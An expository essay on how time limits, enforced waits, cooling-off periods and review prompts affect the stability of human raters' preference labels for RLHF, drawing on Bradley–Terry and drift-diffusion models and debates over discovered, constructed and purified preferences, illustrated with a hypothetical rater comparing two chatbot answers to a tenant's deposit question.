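# Deliberation Time, Cooling-Off and the Stability of Elicited Preferences

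## What raters are asked for, and what it means for a preference to be stable

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare the chatbots' answers, and they train later versions on the results. A rater is a person who judges AI outputs or other items, for pay or on request. Each recorded judgement, most often of which of two responses is better, is called a label. Raters commonly choose in under a minute, and some choose differently when shown the same pair again. Research on deliberation time and the stability of preferences examines whether and how people's choices change when they must hurry, must wait or are asked to reconsider. Much of that research concerns choices in laboratory experiments, purchases and legal disputes, so applying it to rating work takes some care.

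The training method that uses these labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) was an early demonstration on language models. Models trained this way wrote better summaries than models ten times their size that had learned from examples alone. Rating responses has since become an industry. The journalist Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. According to an internal document that Cox obtained (2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*), some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Other AI systems and automatic checks now supply part of the feedback, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that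 preference labels remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### One labelling task

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that the landlord is keeping the deposit over a stain that was there on moving-in day, and asks what to do. The chatbot drafts two responses. Response A sympathises, explains at some length how such disputes tend to go, and suggests a calm letter. Response B lists four steps, starting with finding the old photographs. Both are accurate. A hypothetical rater, Ruth, reads the prompt and both responses and has to say which is more helpful.

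A rater's screen might look like the one in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), with the conversation on the left, the two responses at the upper right, and a three-point scale below them (prefer A, neutral, prefer B). The study's 32 raters were professionals from an in-house team. Their median judgement took 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness, excluding idle pauses longer than 30 seconds.

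Raters take longer over harder material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain choice between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query took about seven minutes. Raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026), some of whose tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, were told to try not to exceed 20 minutes. They could not declare a tie and were told to pick a side "even if it feels like a coin toss". Time on the screen does not guarantee that a rater has read the text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) blurred all the text so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse, and excluded the 1.9% of trials in which a rater had read less than a tenth of the words.

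When a rater chooses between two responses, the dataset usually records only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It doesn't record whether the rater hesitated or read to the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such records as ground truth, because raters judge under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

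The developer trains a reward model on a large number of these records. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is then used in place of Ruth's judgment. In the last stage, the chatbot produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn clicks into scores, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

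P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, and P(A over B) is the probability that the rater picks A. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2 and 95% when it is higher by 3. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. For this reason, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) constrains the scores to sum to zero.

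For each label, the reward model's current scores imply a probability for the click Ruth actually made. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the derivation. If the reward model scores A 0.5 higher than B, the loss is 0.47 for a click on A and 0.97 for a click on B. Each click pushes the gap between the two scores in proportion to how improbable the click was, so a careless click that contradicts a confident prediction has more effect than a careful click that confirms it.

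The formula assumes that Ruth has a fixed amount of liking for each response, on a single scale, and that her clicks are noisy readings of the difference. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the noise shows most when the two scores are close. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that the formula also assumes preferences never run in a circle, one number captures everything the rater cares about, and labels are independent of each other, with no differences between raters. Real data often violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that circles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Ruth could prefer A to B for its warmth, B to some third response for its clear steps, and that third response to A because it is short. Differences between raters are also a problem, because pairwise clicks alone cannot reveal what mixture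 of tastes produced them, and finding out takes rankings of three or more responses.

Under Bradley–Terry, a person whose preference never changes will still sometimes contradict herself. If Ruth picks A with probability p each time, independently, she gives the same answer on two occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)². Self-agreement is the share of repeated items on which a person gives the same answer both times. By this formula, expected self-agreement is 61% for a gap of 1, 79% for a gap of 2 and 91% for a gap of 3. This variation, which reflects no change in what the person prefers, is called choice noise.

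Raters also differ in how much noise they add. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each rater a commitment parameter, which in effect multiplies the gap. A rater at 1 follows the formula, and a rater at 0 clicks at random. One contractor told Cox of giving "zero attention to the results" and either choosing randomly or deliberately picking the worst response, which would require a negative commitment. Commitment and strength of preference can't be distinguished on a single pair, because a gap of 2 at half commitment produces the same 73% as a gap of 1 at full commitment. So if some procedure raises Ruth's self-agreement on the tenant's question, she may have become more careful, or she may have come to like A more.

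Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the rater had a preference at all. One rater in the data they examined scored the same exchange, a hello and a stock offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They take these scores as answers with no preference behind them. They think a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. It may also be a constructed preference, which the rater forms while answering, using whatever the question makes salient. They object that a model of noisy choice does not separate a weak preference from an absent one, or either of them from a lean that the wording or order of the options produced. The objection seems fair, at least when the clicks are the only data.

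### Four procedures that act on time

The formula doesn't include time, so a click after four seconds counts the same in the loss as a click after four minutes. A designer who suspects that they shouldn't count the same can change the screen in any of four ways.

A time limit is a deadline by which the rater must answer. On Ruth's screen, a clock would count down from 30 seconds, and at zero the page would move on. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) set a mild limit of two minutes per response to imitate users who judge quickly. Time pressure in paid work is often less explicit. The 20 minutes in *JudgmentBench* were a request, and some employers give raters an average estimated time for each task. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, more than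 half of those given such estimates felt the times were often too short for accurate work.

During an enforced wait, the rater can see the options but cannot answer until a set period has passed. Ruth would find the submit button grey for the first ten seconds. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used this wait with experts judging paintings, ten seconds for each pair and five for each single image. The software could keep the experts on the page but could not ensure that they looked at the paintings.

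A cooling-off period is either a delay meant to let emotion subside or a period after a choice in which the person can withdraw it. If the tenant's message had been abusive, the screen might have held the pair back until the next morning. Or Ruth might have been able to withdraw any of the day's answers until midnight. These periods are more familiar from consumer and gun law than from rating tools. The painting study included a two-day rest, but it was between two different tasks, comparing pairs and scoring single images.

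A review prompt asks a rater to look again at an answer they have already given and lets them change it. After her click, Ruth would read: "You chose A. Please reread both responses. Keep A, or change to B?" *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) did not use a review prompt, because it let raters revise their selections until they completed a case but did not ask them to reconsider. The study by He and colleagues came closer. Its raters watched a replay of their own session and talked through their reasons, which took a median of three and a half minutes per item for helpfulness and nearly five for harmlessness. But the study was collecting explanations of the original answers, not second answers.

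### Three questions to ask of any procedure

Suppose a designer adds one of these to Ruth's screen and wants to know whether it worked. "Worked" could mean any of three things, which people often confuse.

- Does the procedure change the average answer? The average here is the share of clicks that go to A, and comparing a group that had the procedure with a group that did not is enough to find out.
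- Does it raise self-agreement? To learn this, a researcher has to show the same person the same pair twice, preferably far enough apart that she is not just remembering. The painting study repeated 30 pairs for each rater, with at least ten other items in between.
- Does it bring answers closer to what the person would endorse? The standard here is her considered preference: one that she holds after adequate information and thought and would endorse on reviewing how she reached it. What counts as adequate is a matter of dispute, and the clicks alone cannot supply the standard.

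Ruth and her two responses can show how these differ. Suppose she sees the tenant's pair every Monday and Thursday for eight weeks, sixteen clicks in all. For the first four weeks she would, after full thought, choose A for its sympathy. Then her own landlord keeps her deposit, and from week five she would choose B for its list. Self-agreement compares Monday with Thursday of the same week, so it never counts this real change of mind as an inconsistency.

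| What Ruth does | Clicks on A (of 16) | Weeks with the same answer twice (of 8) | Clicks she would stand by (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure: clicks the longer response | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Time limit: clicks the response she can finish | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| No procedure: clicks the response on the left | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Review prompt on Thursday: keeps Monday's answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, plus an enforced wait on Monday: reads both | 8 | 8 | 16 |

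Suppose Ruth, a rater, always clicks A, the longer response, because it looks more thorough. With a 15-second limit, she has time to finish reading only B, so she always clicks B. Her average answer has moved from one extreme to the other, but her self-agreement is perfect in both cases, and in both she is right half the time by her own considered standard.

Suppose a rater always clicks the option on the left. In odd weeks, A is on the left on Monday and on the right on Thursday, and in even weeks the order is reversed, so she contradicts herself every week. If a review prompt on Thursday shows her Monday's answer and asks whether she wants to keep it, she always does, and her self-agreement rises from zero to 100%. But A still gets half the clicks, and she would still stand by only half of her answers.

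If Mondays then have an enforced wait, long enough that the rater reads both responses out of boredom, she picks the one she would stand by. She clicks A for four weeks and B for four. The average and her self-agreement are unchanged, but she would now stand by all sixteen clicks.

Real raters show recognisable but less tidy versions of these habits. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* tested every rater for a bias towards the left or right option and discarded all judgements from anyone with a significant bias. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She may agree with herself often and her preference may be genuine, but it isn't about what the question was meant to measure, and repeating the question won't reveal this.

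A reward model would do little to distinguish Ruth's cases. In each of the last three rows of the table, her sixteen clicks split evenly between A and B, so a Bradley–Terry model fit to her labels gives the two responses equal scores. The scores are the same whether she was clicking the response on the left, repeating Monday's answer or choosing exactly what she would stand by.

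## When a changed answer counts as a better one

In the last of those cases, we could call Ruth's sixteen clicks right only because we had stipulated what she would choose after full thought. Nobody knows this about a real rater. Suppose Ruth picks A for the tenant, the screen makes her wait a minute, and she then picks B. She may have preferred B all along, she may have formed that preference during the minute, or both answers may be guesses. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about which of these is most common, and some doubt that the first ever happens.

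### Discovered preferences

Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, thought that people have coherent preferences but have to find out what they are through reflection and practice. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people's early answers to an unfamiliar question contain errors, but with experience and enough at stake the errors shrink and people's choices come to reflect what they wanted from the start. If Plott was right, a designer who gives Ruth more time and practice can usually trust her later answer over her earlier one.

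The hypothesis is hard to refute. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, noted that it appears to protect standard theory from contrary experimental results, since a defender can always reply that the participants had too little opportunity or incentive to learn. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discussed a similar interpretation of the surveys that inform public policy, which treats inconsistent answers as errors in what people state rather than as evidence against the theory. But the hypothesis does make one prediction that could prove false, that inconsistencies should fade as people repeat a task for real money. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, reports that they often persisted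 in experiments he and his colleagues ran in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's more basic objection was that Plott used psychology to explain errors but treated correct choices as needing no explanation. Kahneman compared this to a theory of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, but the same cue usually helps them judge distances correctly. If choice works like this, the habits behind Ruth's careless clicks are also behind her careful ones, and removing them would not leave a pure preference.

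Philosophers have tried to describe good conditions for judgement without assuming that the answer exists beforehand. Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. John Rawls (1971) defined "considered judgements" as those people make when their capacity to judge is least likely to be distorted, so he excluded judgements made with hesitation, in fear or anger, or by someone who stands to gain. Rawls was writing about justice, and he allowed that people may revise even a considered judgement when it conflicts with principles they find convincing. Under Brandt's standard, Ruth would read up on deposit disputes before choosing. Rawls's standard would exclude the clicks she made while upset. It might also exclude some she made while paid by the item, though she gains there by finishing quickly, not by picking A or B.

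### Constructed preferences

Slovic thinks that people's preferences often don't exist until someone asks for them. He begins *The Construction of Preference* by comparing three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, whose pitches Slovic likens to preferences, says they are nothing until he calls them.

His main evidence is the preference reversal. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. When the gamblers chose between the bets, they split about equally. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the 79-chip bet higher 88% of the time.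 Even among those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the 79-chip one. Slovic argues that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money. When experimenters replaced the money with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The effect can be large. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme. Something similar could happen to Ruth if she had to choose between A and B on one screen and score each out of 100 on another.

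In 1979 Plott and David Grether set out to discredit the psychologists' findings of preference reversals as applied to economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the possibility that participants behave oddly around psychologists, and designed their experiments around them, but the reversals remained. In the 1990s other economists eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A follower of Plott can argue that participants in these markets discovered their preferences, but harsh penalties also give people a reason to adopt any consistent rule, whether or not they wanted its results beforehand. The market results therefore don't show which of the two views is right.

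If people do not look up their preferences, they must construct them. Payne, Bettman and Johnson, whose work Slovic draws on, describe an "adaptive decision maker" who changes strategy with the task and the time available. This person may start from one salient number and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, ignore small differences, or bring in new considerations that favour the option she is leaning towards. Given ten seconds, Ruth might pick whichever response looks better organised, and given two minutes she might also find reasons for that choice. The extra time lets her develop her answer further, but it doesn't necessarily bring that answer closer to a preference she already held.

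Even if people construct their preferences when asked, some answers can be better than others. Slovic quotes advice that he, Gregory and Lichtenstein gave to designers of surveys on environmental values, which was to work as architects, who build, and not as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Preferences can be built well or badly, so on this view a later answer is better if the process that led to it was better. Slovic allows that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully.

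### Purified preferences and their critics

Many behavioural economists accept that choices depend on irrelevant context, but they treat this as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without it. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's standard is the decision people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This approach is called preference purification. A designer who adds a wait to bring out what Ruth "really" thinks is attempting something similar.

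Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification rests on an implausible picture of people, in which an error-free chooser sits inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They ask the reader to imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasures of cake, and he can resist any temptation he decides to resist. They then ask whether the position of the cake still affects him.

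Infante and colleagues think SuperReasoner's choice can still depend on which food is at the front. Suppose all his reasons together do not settle whether cake or fruit is more valuable. He still feels drawn, as Joe does, to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by going along with it. A critic might insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. But then SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and it would be odd to say that this ranking had been hidden in Joe.

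Infante and colleagues also reject the idea that the inner chooser is slow, deliberate thought. If it were, longer deliberation would have special authority. Slow thinking probably evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes and mostly supports them, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

They also discuss a well-documented change of mind. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices that the economist Maurice Allais had devised:

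- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000 with an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage was offered two choices. He first took a certain $500,000 over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, and he took a 10% chance of $2,500,000 over an 11% chance of $500,000. Many people answer the same way, but the two answers are inconsistent under his own theory, expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Let u be the value of $500,000 and v the value of $2,500,000, with nothing worth zero. The first answer implies u > 0.10v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10v. The second implies the opposite, 0.10v > 0.11u.

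Savage then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the other 11 mattered. With those, each choice was whether to give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he reversed his answer to the second choice and felt that he had corrected an error. He had in effect answered a third question and, because he felt surer of that answer, used it to overrule one of the others. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think that this particular sequence of reflections led to the only correct resolution.

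The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preference Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise, replied that purification needs no inner agent. In his example, someone who cares about her health goes on sugar binges and regrets each one straight afterwards. He argued that her regret and general concern for her health are enough evidence that she would choose fruit if fully rational. In their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked, but maintained that his example still relies on an inner agent.

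A defender could instead define purified preferences by consistency alone, as those a person would have if she removed the conflicts among her attitudes with as few changes as possible. This avoids claims about hidden mental processes, but it does not always identify a single set of preferences. If Ruth's preferences among three responses form a cycle, reversing any one preference removes the cycle. These changes are equally small, but each ranks a different response first.

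Kahneman made a different reply in emails of 2015 that Sugden later published. He wrote that people's choices depend on context, but that people also have preferences about the context in which they answer. Most would say that they are more themselves when they are calm and have had time to reflect. On this view, the later answer gets its authority from the person, not from a theory of rationality. Sugden doubted that people often think in terms of a true self, or that they always take the calm self to be the true one. He also pointed out that the preference about context must itself be stable across contexts. If Ruth favours her calm answers when she is calm and her heated ones when she is heated, asking her which she prefers does not settle which should count.

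Endorsement also matters in deciding which inconsistencies need correcting. Ferreira's *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?* distinguishes inconsistent behaviour that people identify with from inconsistent behaviour that they judge to be a mistake. Ruth contradicted her earlier answers when she moved from A to B for good after her landlord kept her deposit, but she would stand by that change. She also contradicted herself when she clicked whatever was on the left, which she would disown. An economist who assumes one fixed preference has to count both as errors, but on Ferreira's account only the second is an error. This seems right for raters, who will sometimes learn something between one month and the next.

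### Six tests for a later answer

Given this dispute, a designer has no direct measure of a considered preference, but can use the arguments on each side to decide what to check when Ruth changes her answer from A to B. Each of the following checks can mislead when used alone.

Endorsement is the most direct test. The designer shows Ruth both answers, tells her how she came to give each, and asks which she stands by. If she picks B, that is evidence that she identifies with the change. But the circumstances in which she is asked can also affect her answer. If disowning an answer meant she had to redo the pair without pay, she would endorse everything, including the clicks she made without reading.

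Stability afterwards means that she still chooses B next week. This is evidence against B being a passing impulse or a misclick. But a rater who repeats her first answer from memory also passes, whatever she based it on. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and reshuffled the layout each time to make remembering harder. Shuffling does not remove influences that recur, however. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers choosing snacks for the following week picked more unhealthy ones in the late afternoon than after lunch. A researcher who always asked at five o'clock might get very stable answers that were still affected by hunger.

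A considered preference should also survive changes to irrelevant features of the procedure, such as which response is on the left. If Ruth keeps choosing B when the designer swaps the sides, position did not produce her answer. But a rater who always clicks the shorter response would also pass. When a rater fails, the test doesn't show which of her answers to keep. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues cite, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap shows that the framing mattered, but not whether one figure is too high or the other too low. Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant. Most people would agree about left and right, but they might disagree about whether Ruth should be in the tenant's mood or her own.

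If Ruth's new answer fits her other answers, that would suggest she is applying some standard across comparisons. If she moved to B because it gives clear steps, she should tend to favour clear steps for other practical questions, and her preferences shouldn't run in a circle. But a rule such as "fewest words wins" would also produce coherent answers, and she might be embarrassed to defend them. One common way to check coherence is to ask whether a trader could take someone's money through a series of swaps. Infante and colleagues note that a person who refuses every exchange is safe from this trader, but what she ends up with depends entirely on what she was first given.

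If Ruth's later answer rests on better information, there is a reason to trust it that does not depend on her mood. This is clearest when the options can be ranked objectively. A customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity has presumably made a mistake, and so has a rater who misses a wrong date in a response. For the tenant's question, Ruth might learn that he has only two weeks to file a claim, which would favour B's list of steps. But true information can be one-sided. If all she reads during the wait is a page on how much people value lists, she may now prefer B for a reason that she would reject if she had also read about what distressed people find helpful.

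Later satisfaction is a better test for a patient or a buyer than for a rater like Ruth, who never has to live with either response. The designer could ask the tenant, or ask Ruth at the end of the week whether she is glad she switched. If she is, she at least still endorses the choice with some hindsight. But people can be satisfied for reasons unrelated to the quality of a choice. Slovic suggests that a patient who works out a strong rationale for a treatment may feel less regret if it goes badly. He recommends this as a way to cope, but it makes satisfaction weak evidence of which treatment the patient preferred. A rater who has just written a good defence of B may be content for the same reason. Reported satisfaction also depends on what people happen to be thinking about when asked.

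Using several tests together helps because each can catch problems the others miss. Swapping the sides does not expose a rater who judges by word count, but showing her the pattern and asking whether she stands by it might. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: answers that last over time, hold up under rewording, predict what the person does and fit with related attitudes. None of the four requires the rater to say whether she endorses her answers, which is a significant omission for labels that are supposed to convey people's values to a model.

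### When two good procedures disagree

All these tests are harder to apply if the procedure has shaped the answer it was meant to uncover. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, looked for this effect among 200 university students in England, using an unpleasant drink of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade. Tufano randomly assigned the students to 32 groups of five or seven. After tasting a sample, each student stated the highest payment they would refuse for drinking 60 ml. The group's median figure became the price, and everyone who had named less drank the mixture and received that price. Each group did this six times.

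If practice helps people discover what the drink is worth to them, randomly assigned groups should not drift apart. Other students' prices gave a student no information about how bad the drink would taste to them, and nobody could buy it back or resell it. In the first round, differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in students' valuations, which was consistent with chance. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%. Variation within groups fell by about half over the same rounds, as students moved towards agreement with their own group and the groups settled on different values.

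This is path dependence, in which the answer a person ends up with depends on the route she took to it. Tufano gives a simple formula for how it might arise:

next bid = last bid + θ × (last price − last bid)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far people move towards the price they last saw. If two students both start at £1.00 with θ at 0.5, and one sees a price of 50p every round while the other sees £1.50, their sixth bids will be about 52p and £1.48. By then both bids have nearly stopped changing, so a researcher who saw only one student's bids could easily mistake the last one for a discovered preference.

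Tufano mentions another experiment, however, by Braga and colleagues, that found no significant pull towards the price. But where the pull exists, a stable answer can't show that the procedure uncovered a preference the person already had. Suppose Ruth's screen has two reasonable versions. One asks her to list the strengths of each response before choosing, and the other asks her to picture herself as the tenant. If she settles on A with one and B with the other, stability can't settle which answer should count.

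One way to find out is to use both procedures, in both orders. Kahneman described an informal study in which people imagined losing a theatre ticket and, separately, losing its price in cash, and said in each case whether they would then buy a ticket. Those who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, but then said they would buy one after losing cash. Those who considered the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer for the lost ticket. Kahneman took this to mean that people regard the answer about cash as closer to what they really think.

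For Ruth's screen, the equivalent would be that raters who list strengths first switch to B after picturing the tenant, while raters who picture the tenant first choose B and keep it after listing strengths. That would be a reason to prefer B, though picturing the tenant might just be harder to forget. If raters keep their first answer, or switch to the answer favored by the last procedure, then their choice depends on the order of the procedures and the result supports neither answer.

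Sometimes people cannot choose between their own conflicting answers. In Kahneman's example, people choose differently between public health programmes depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost. When shown the conflict, they were "dumbfounded" and had no strong sense that either version was more revealing. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest discarding choices that people made when they could not attend properly or take in the information. They would respect the preferences that hold in every remaining context and accept ambiguity elsewhere. On a rating screen, that could mean recording that Ruth has no settled preference, which is different from recording that she finds A and B equally good.

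A developer who needs a single number can still produce one. Infante and colleagues accept adjusting inconsistent choices to fit a model, as long as nobody claims that the person had the adjusted preferences all along. They compare this to a model of unemployment that assigns every job seeker one home address, although some people have two homes and some have none. Someone still has to choose the rule for making the adjustment. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some average of the two, or neither. They think it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. If both of Ruth's answers are stable and she endorses both, that distinction can't decide between them. The developer then has to decide whether the labels are meant to record what a careful reader admires or what someone in the tenant's position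 would want.

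## How thinking time enters models of choice

Ruth might choose differently after a minute than after five seconds because the extra time lets her see more clearly which response she already prefers, or because it changes her preference. Psychologists and economists have modelled both possibilities, and the models predict different effects when a designer hurries her.

### The drift-diffusion model

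In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. When Ruth begins to compare the responses, a running tally starts at zero. Thoughts in favour of A raise it and thoughts in favour of B lower it. On average it changes by v per unit of time, where v, the drift, is how much more she likes A than B. Random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time makes the tally fluctuate around that trend, depending on which sentence she is looking at or what she happens to remember. She clicks A if the tally reaches +a before −a, and B if it reaches −a first. A cautious rater has a high threshold a, and a time limit presumably works by lowering it.

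Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The term tanh(av) is the share of clicks on A minus the share on B. If Ruth has no preference, v is zero and the average time is a².

Suppose v is 0.5 and Ruth's threshold is 2. She clicks A 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average, or about half a minute if one unit is ten seconds. Then her employer asks her to speed up, and she lowers her threshold to 1. Now she takes about nine seconds on average and clicks A only 73% of the time. Her expected self-agreement falls from 79% to 61%, even though v, and therefore her preference, hasn't changed.

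Comparing the two formulas for P(A over B) shows that the Bradley–Terry gap between the scores equals 2av, so it falls from 2 to 1. A developer who fitted the Bradley–Terry model to her clicks would therefore conclude that she now liked A less.

| Ruth's state | Drift v | Threshold a | Clicks on A | Self-agreement | Average time | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate preference, careful | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 79% | 3.05 | 2 |
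| Moderate preference, hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.92 | 1 |
| Strong preference, hurried | 1 | 1 | 88% | 79% | 0.76 | 2 |
| No preference, careful | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 4.00 | 0 |

A careful rater with a moderate preference makes the same choices as a hurried rater with a strong one. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that choices alone reveal only the product of threshold (how cautious the rater is) and drift (how strong the preference is). The same problem arises in experiments where people learn by trial and error which option is rewarded. Researchers often estimate how sensitive participants are to rewards, but *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) shows that this estimate is proportional to the participants' caution.

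Response times can separate caution from preference. For the careful Ruth, the difference between her shares (88% minus 12%) divided by her average time is 0.25, which equals v/a. Half her Bradley–Terry gap is 1, which equals av. Multiplying the two gives v² = 0.25, so v is 0.5. For the hurried Ruth, v/a and av are both 0.5, so v is again 0.5. This works if the model is right, the same rater has judged the same pair many times, and the recorded time covers only her deciding. Rating projects rarely meet the last two conditions.

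In this model, hurrying Ruth makes her preference for A look weaker but can't turn it into a preference for B. She still clicks A more than half the time, however low her threshold.

### Models in which more time reverses the choice

Dual-process accounts, which Kahneman helped popularise, hold that a quick automatic reaction comes first and that slower reasoning may override it. Suppose Ruth's quick reaction favours A 80% of the time, because A is warm, and her slower reasoning favours B 80% of the time, because the tenant needs a plan. She chooses A 65% of the time if the slower reasoning finishes before her click in a quarter of cases, but only 35% of the time if it does so in three quarters of cases.

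A reversal can also happen within a single process if the rater notices different qualities of the responses at different times. Ruth can see that B is a numbered list before she reads a word of it, but she has to read A to notice its sympathy. Suppose the drift is −1 for the first unit of time and +1 after that, and the screen makes her answer at a fixed time, when she picks whichever response the tally favours. She picks A 16% of the time if she answers after one unit, and 84% of the time if she answers after four. Her expected self-agreement is 73% in both cases, so a designer who checked only self-agreement would see no difference between the two screens.

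Raters may leave some qualities out of the tally because they stop reading too soon. The 300 raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* often decided before finishing the text. The words they skipped clustered near the ends of the responses, and they skipped more of the response they went on to reject. If the best thing about B is its last step, a rater who stops reading B halfway will not count it.

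Gabaix and Laibson (2017) proposed a model of a different process, mental simulation, in which people struggle to imagine the future. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, in *Waiting to Choose*, adapt it to explain why a wait might make people more patient. In their version, a person knows what an option would give her now but has to simulate what it would give her later. Each simulation is right on average but noisy. Because she knows this, she counts only part of what she imagines and otherwise keeps to a default guess of zero. After N simulations, the part she counts is

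D(N) = 1 / (1 + γ(N) × α)

Here α is the variance of the simulation noise divided by the variance of the true values, and γ(N) shrinks as the number of simulations grows. Imas and colleagues write that D falls with more simulations, but D rises in their formula, as their argument requires.

If the simulations are independent and the person averages them, γ(N) is 1/N. With α at 1, she counts on average half of a later benefit after one simulation, two thirds after two and four fifths after four. If she can have 6 now or 10 later, she would take the 6 after one simulation, when she values the 10 at 5 on average, but would wait after two, when she values it at 6.7.

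In this model, too, extra time reduces noise, but the noise has a predictable effect because it makes the person discount later outcomes but not immediate ones. Extra time therefore makes her more patient, as having to wait did for Imas and colleagues' participants. It also brings her closer to what she would choose if she could foresee the outcomes, which is a better reason to trust a later answer than the other two models provide. It is less clear how much this helps Ruth, who would have to imagine the tenant's future rather than her own. Doing so might favour the old photographs over the calm letter.

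### Telling a clearer preference from a changed one

To find out whether time only reduces noise, a researcher could show Ruth the same pairs several times, sometimes with a time limit and sometimes without, and compare her hurried and unhurried answers to each pair. If time only reduces noise, a hurried answer should agree with an unhurried one more often than two hurried answers agree with each other, and less often than two unhurried ones do. In the worked example, two hurried answers agree 61% of the time, two unhurried answers 79%, and one of each 68%. In the example where the list registers first and the sympathy later, two early answers agree 73% of the time and so do two late ones, but an early answer agrees with a late one only 27% of the time. Such a result would show that time had reversed some of her choices.

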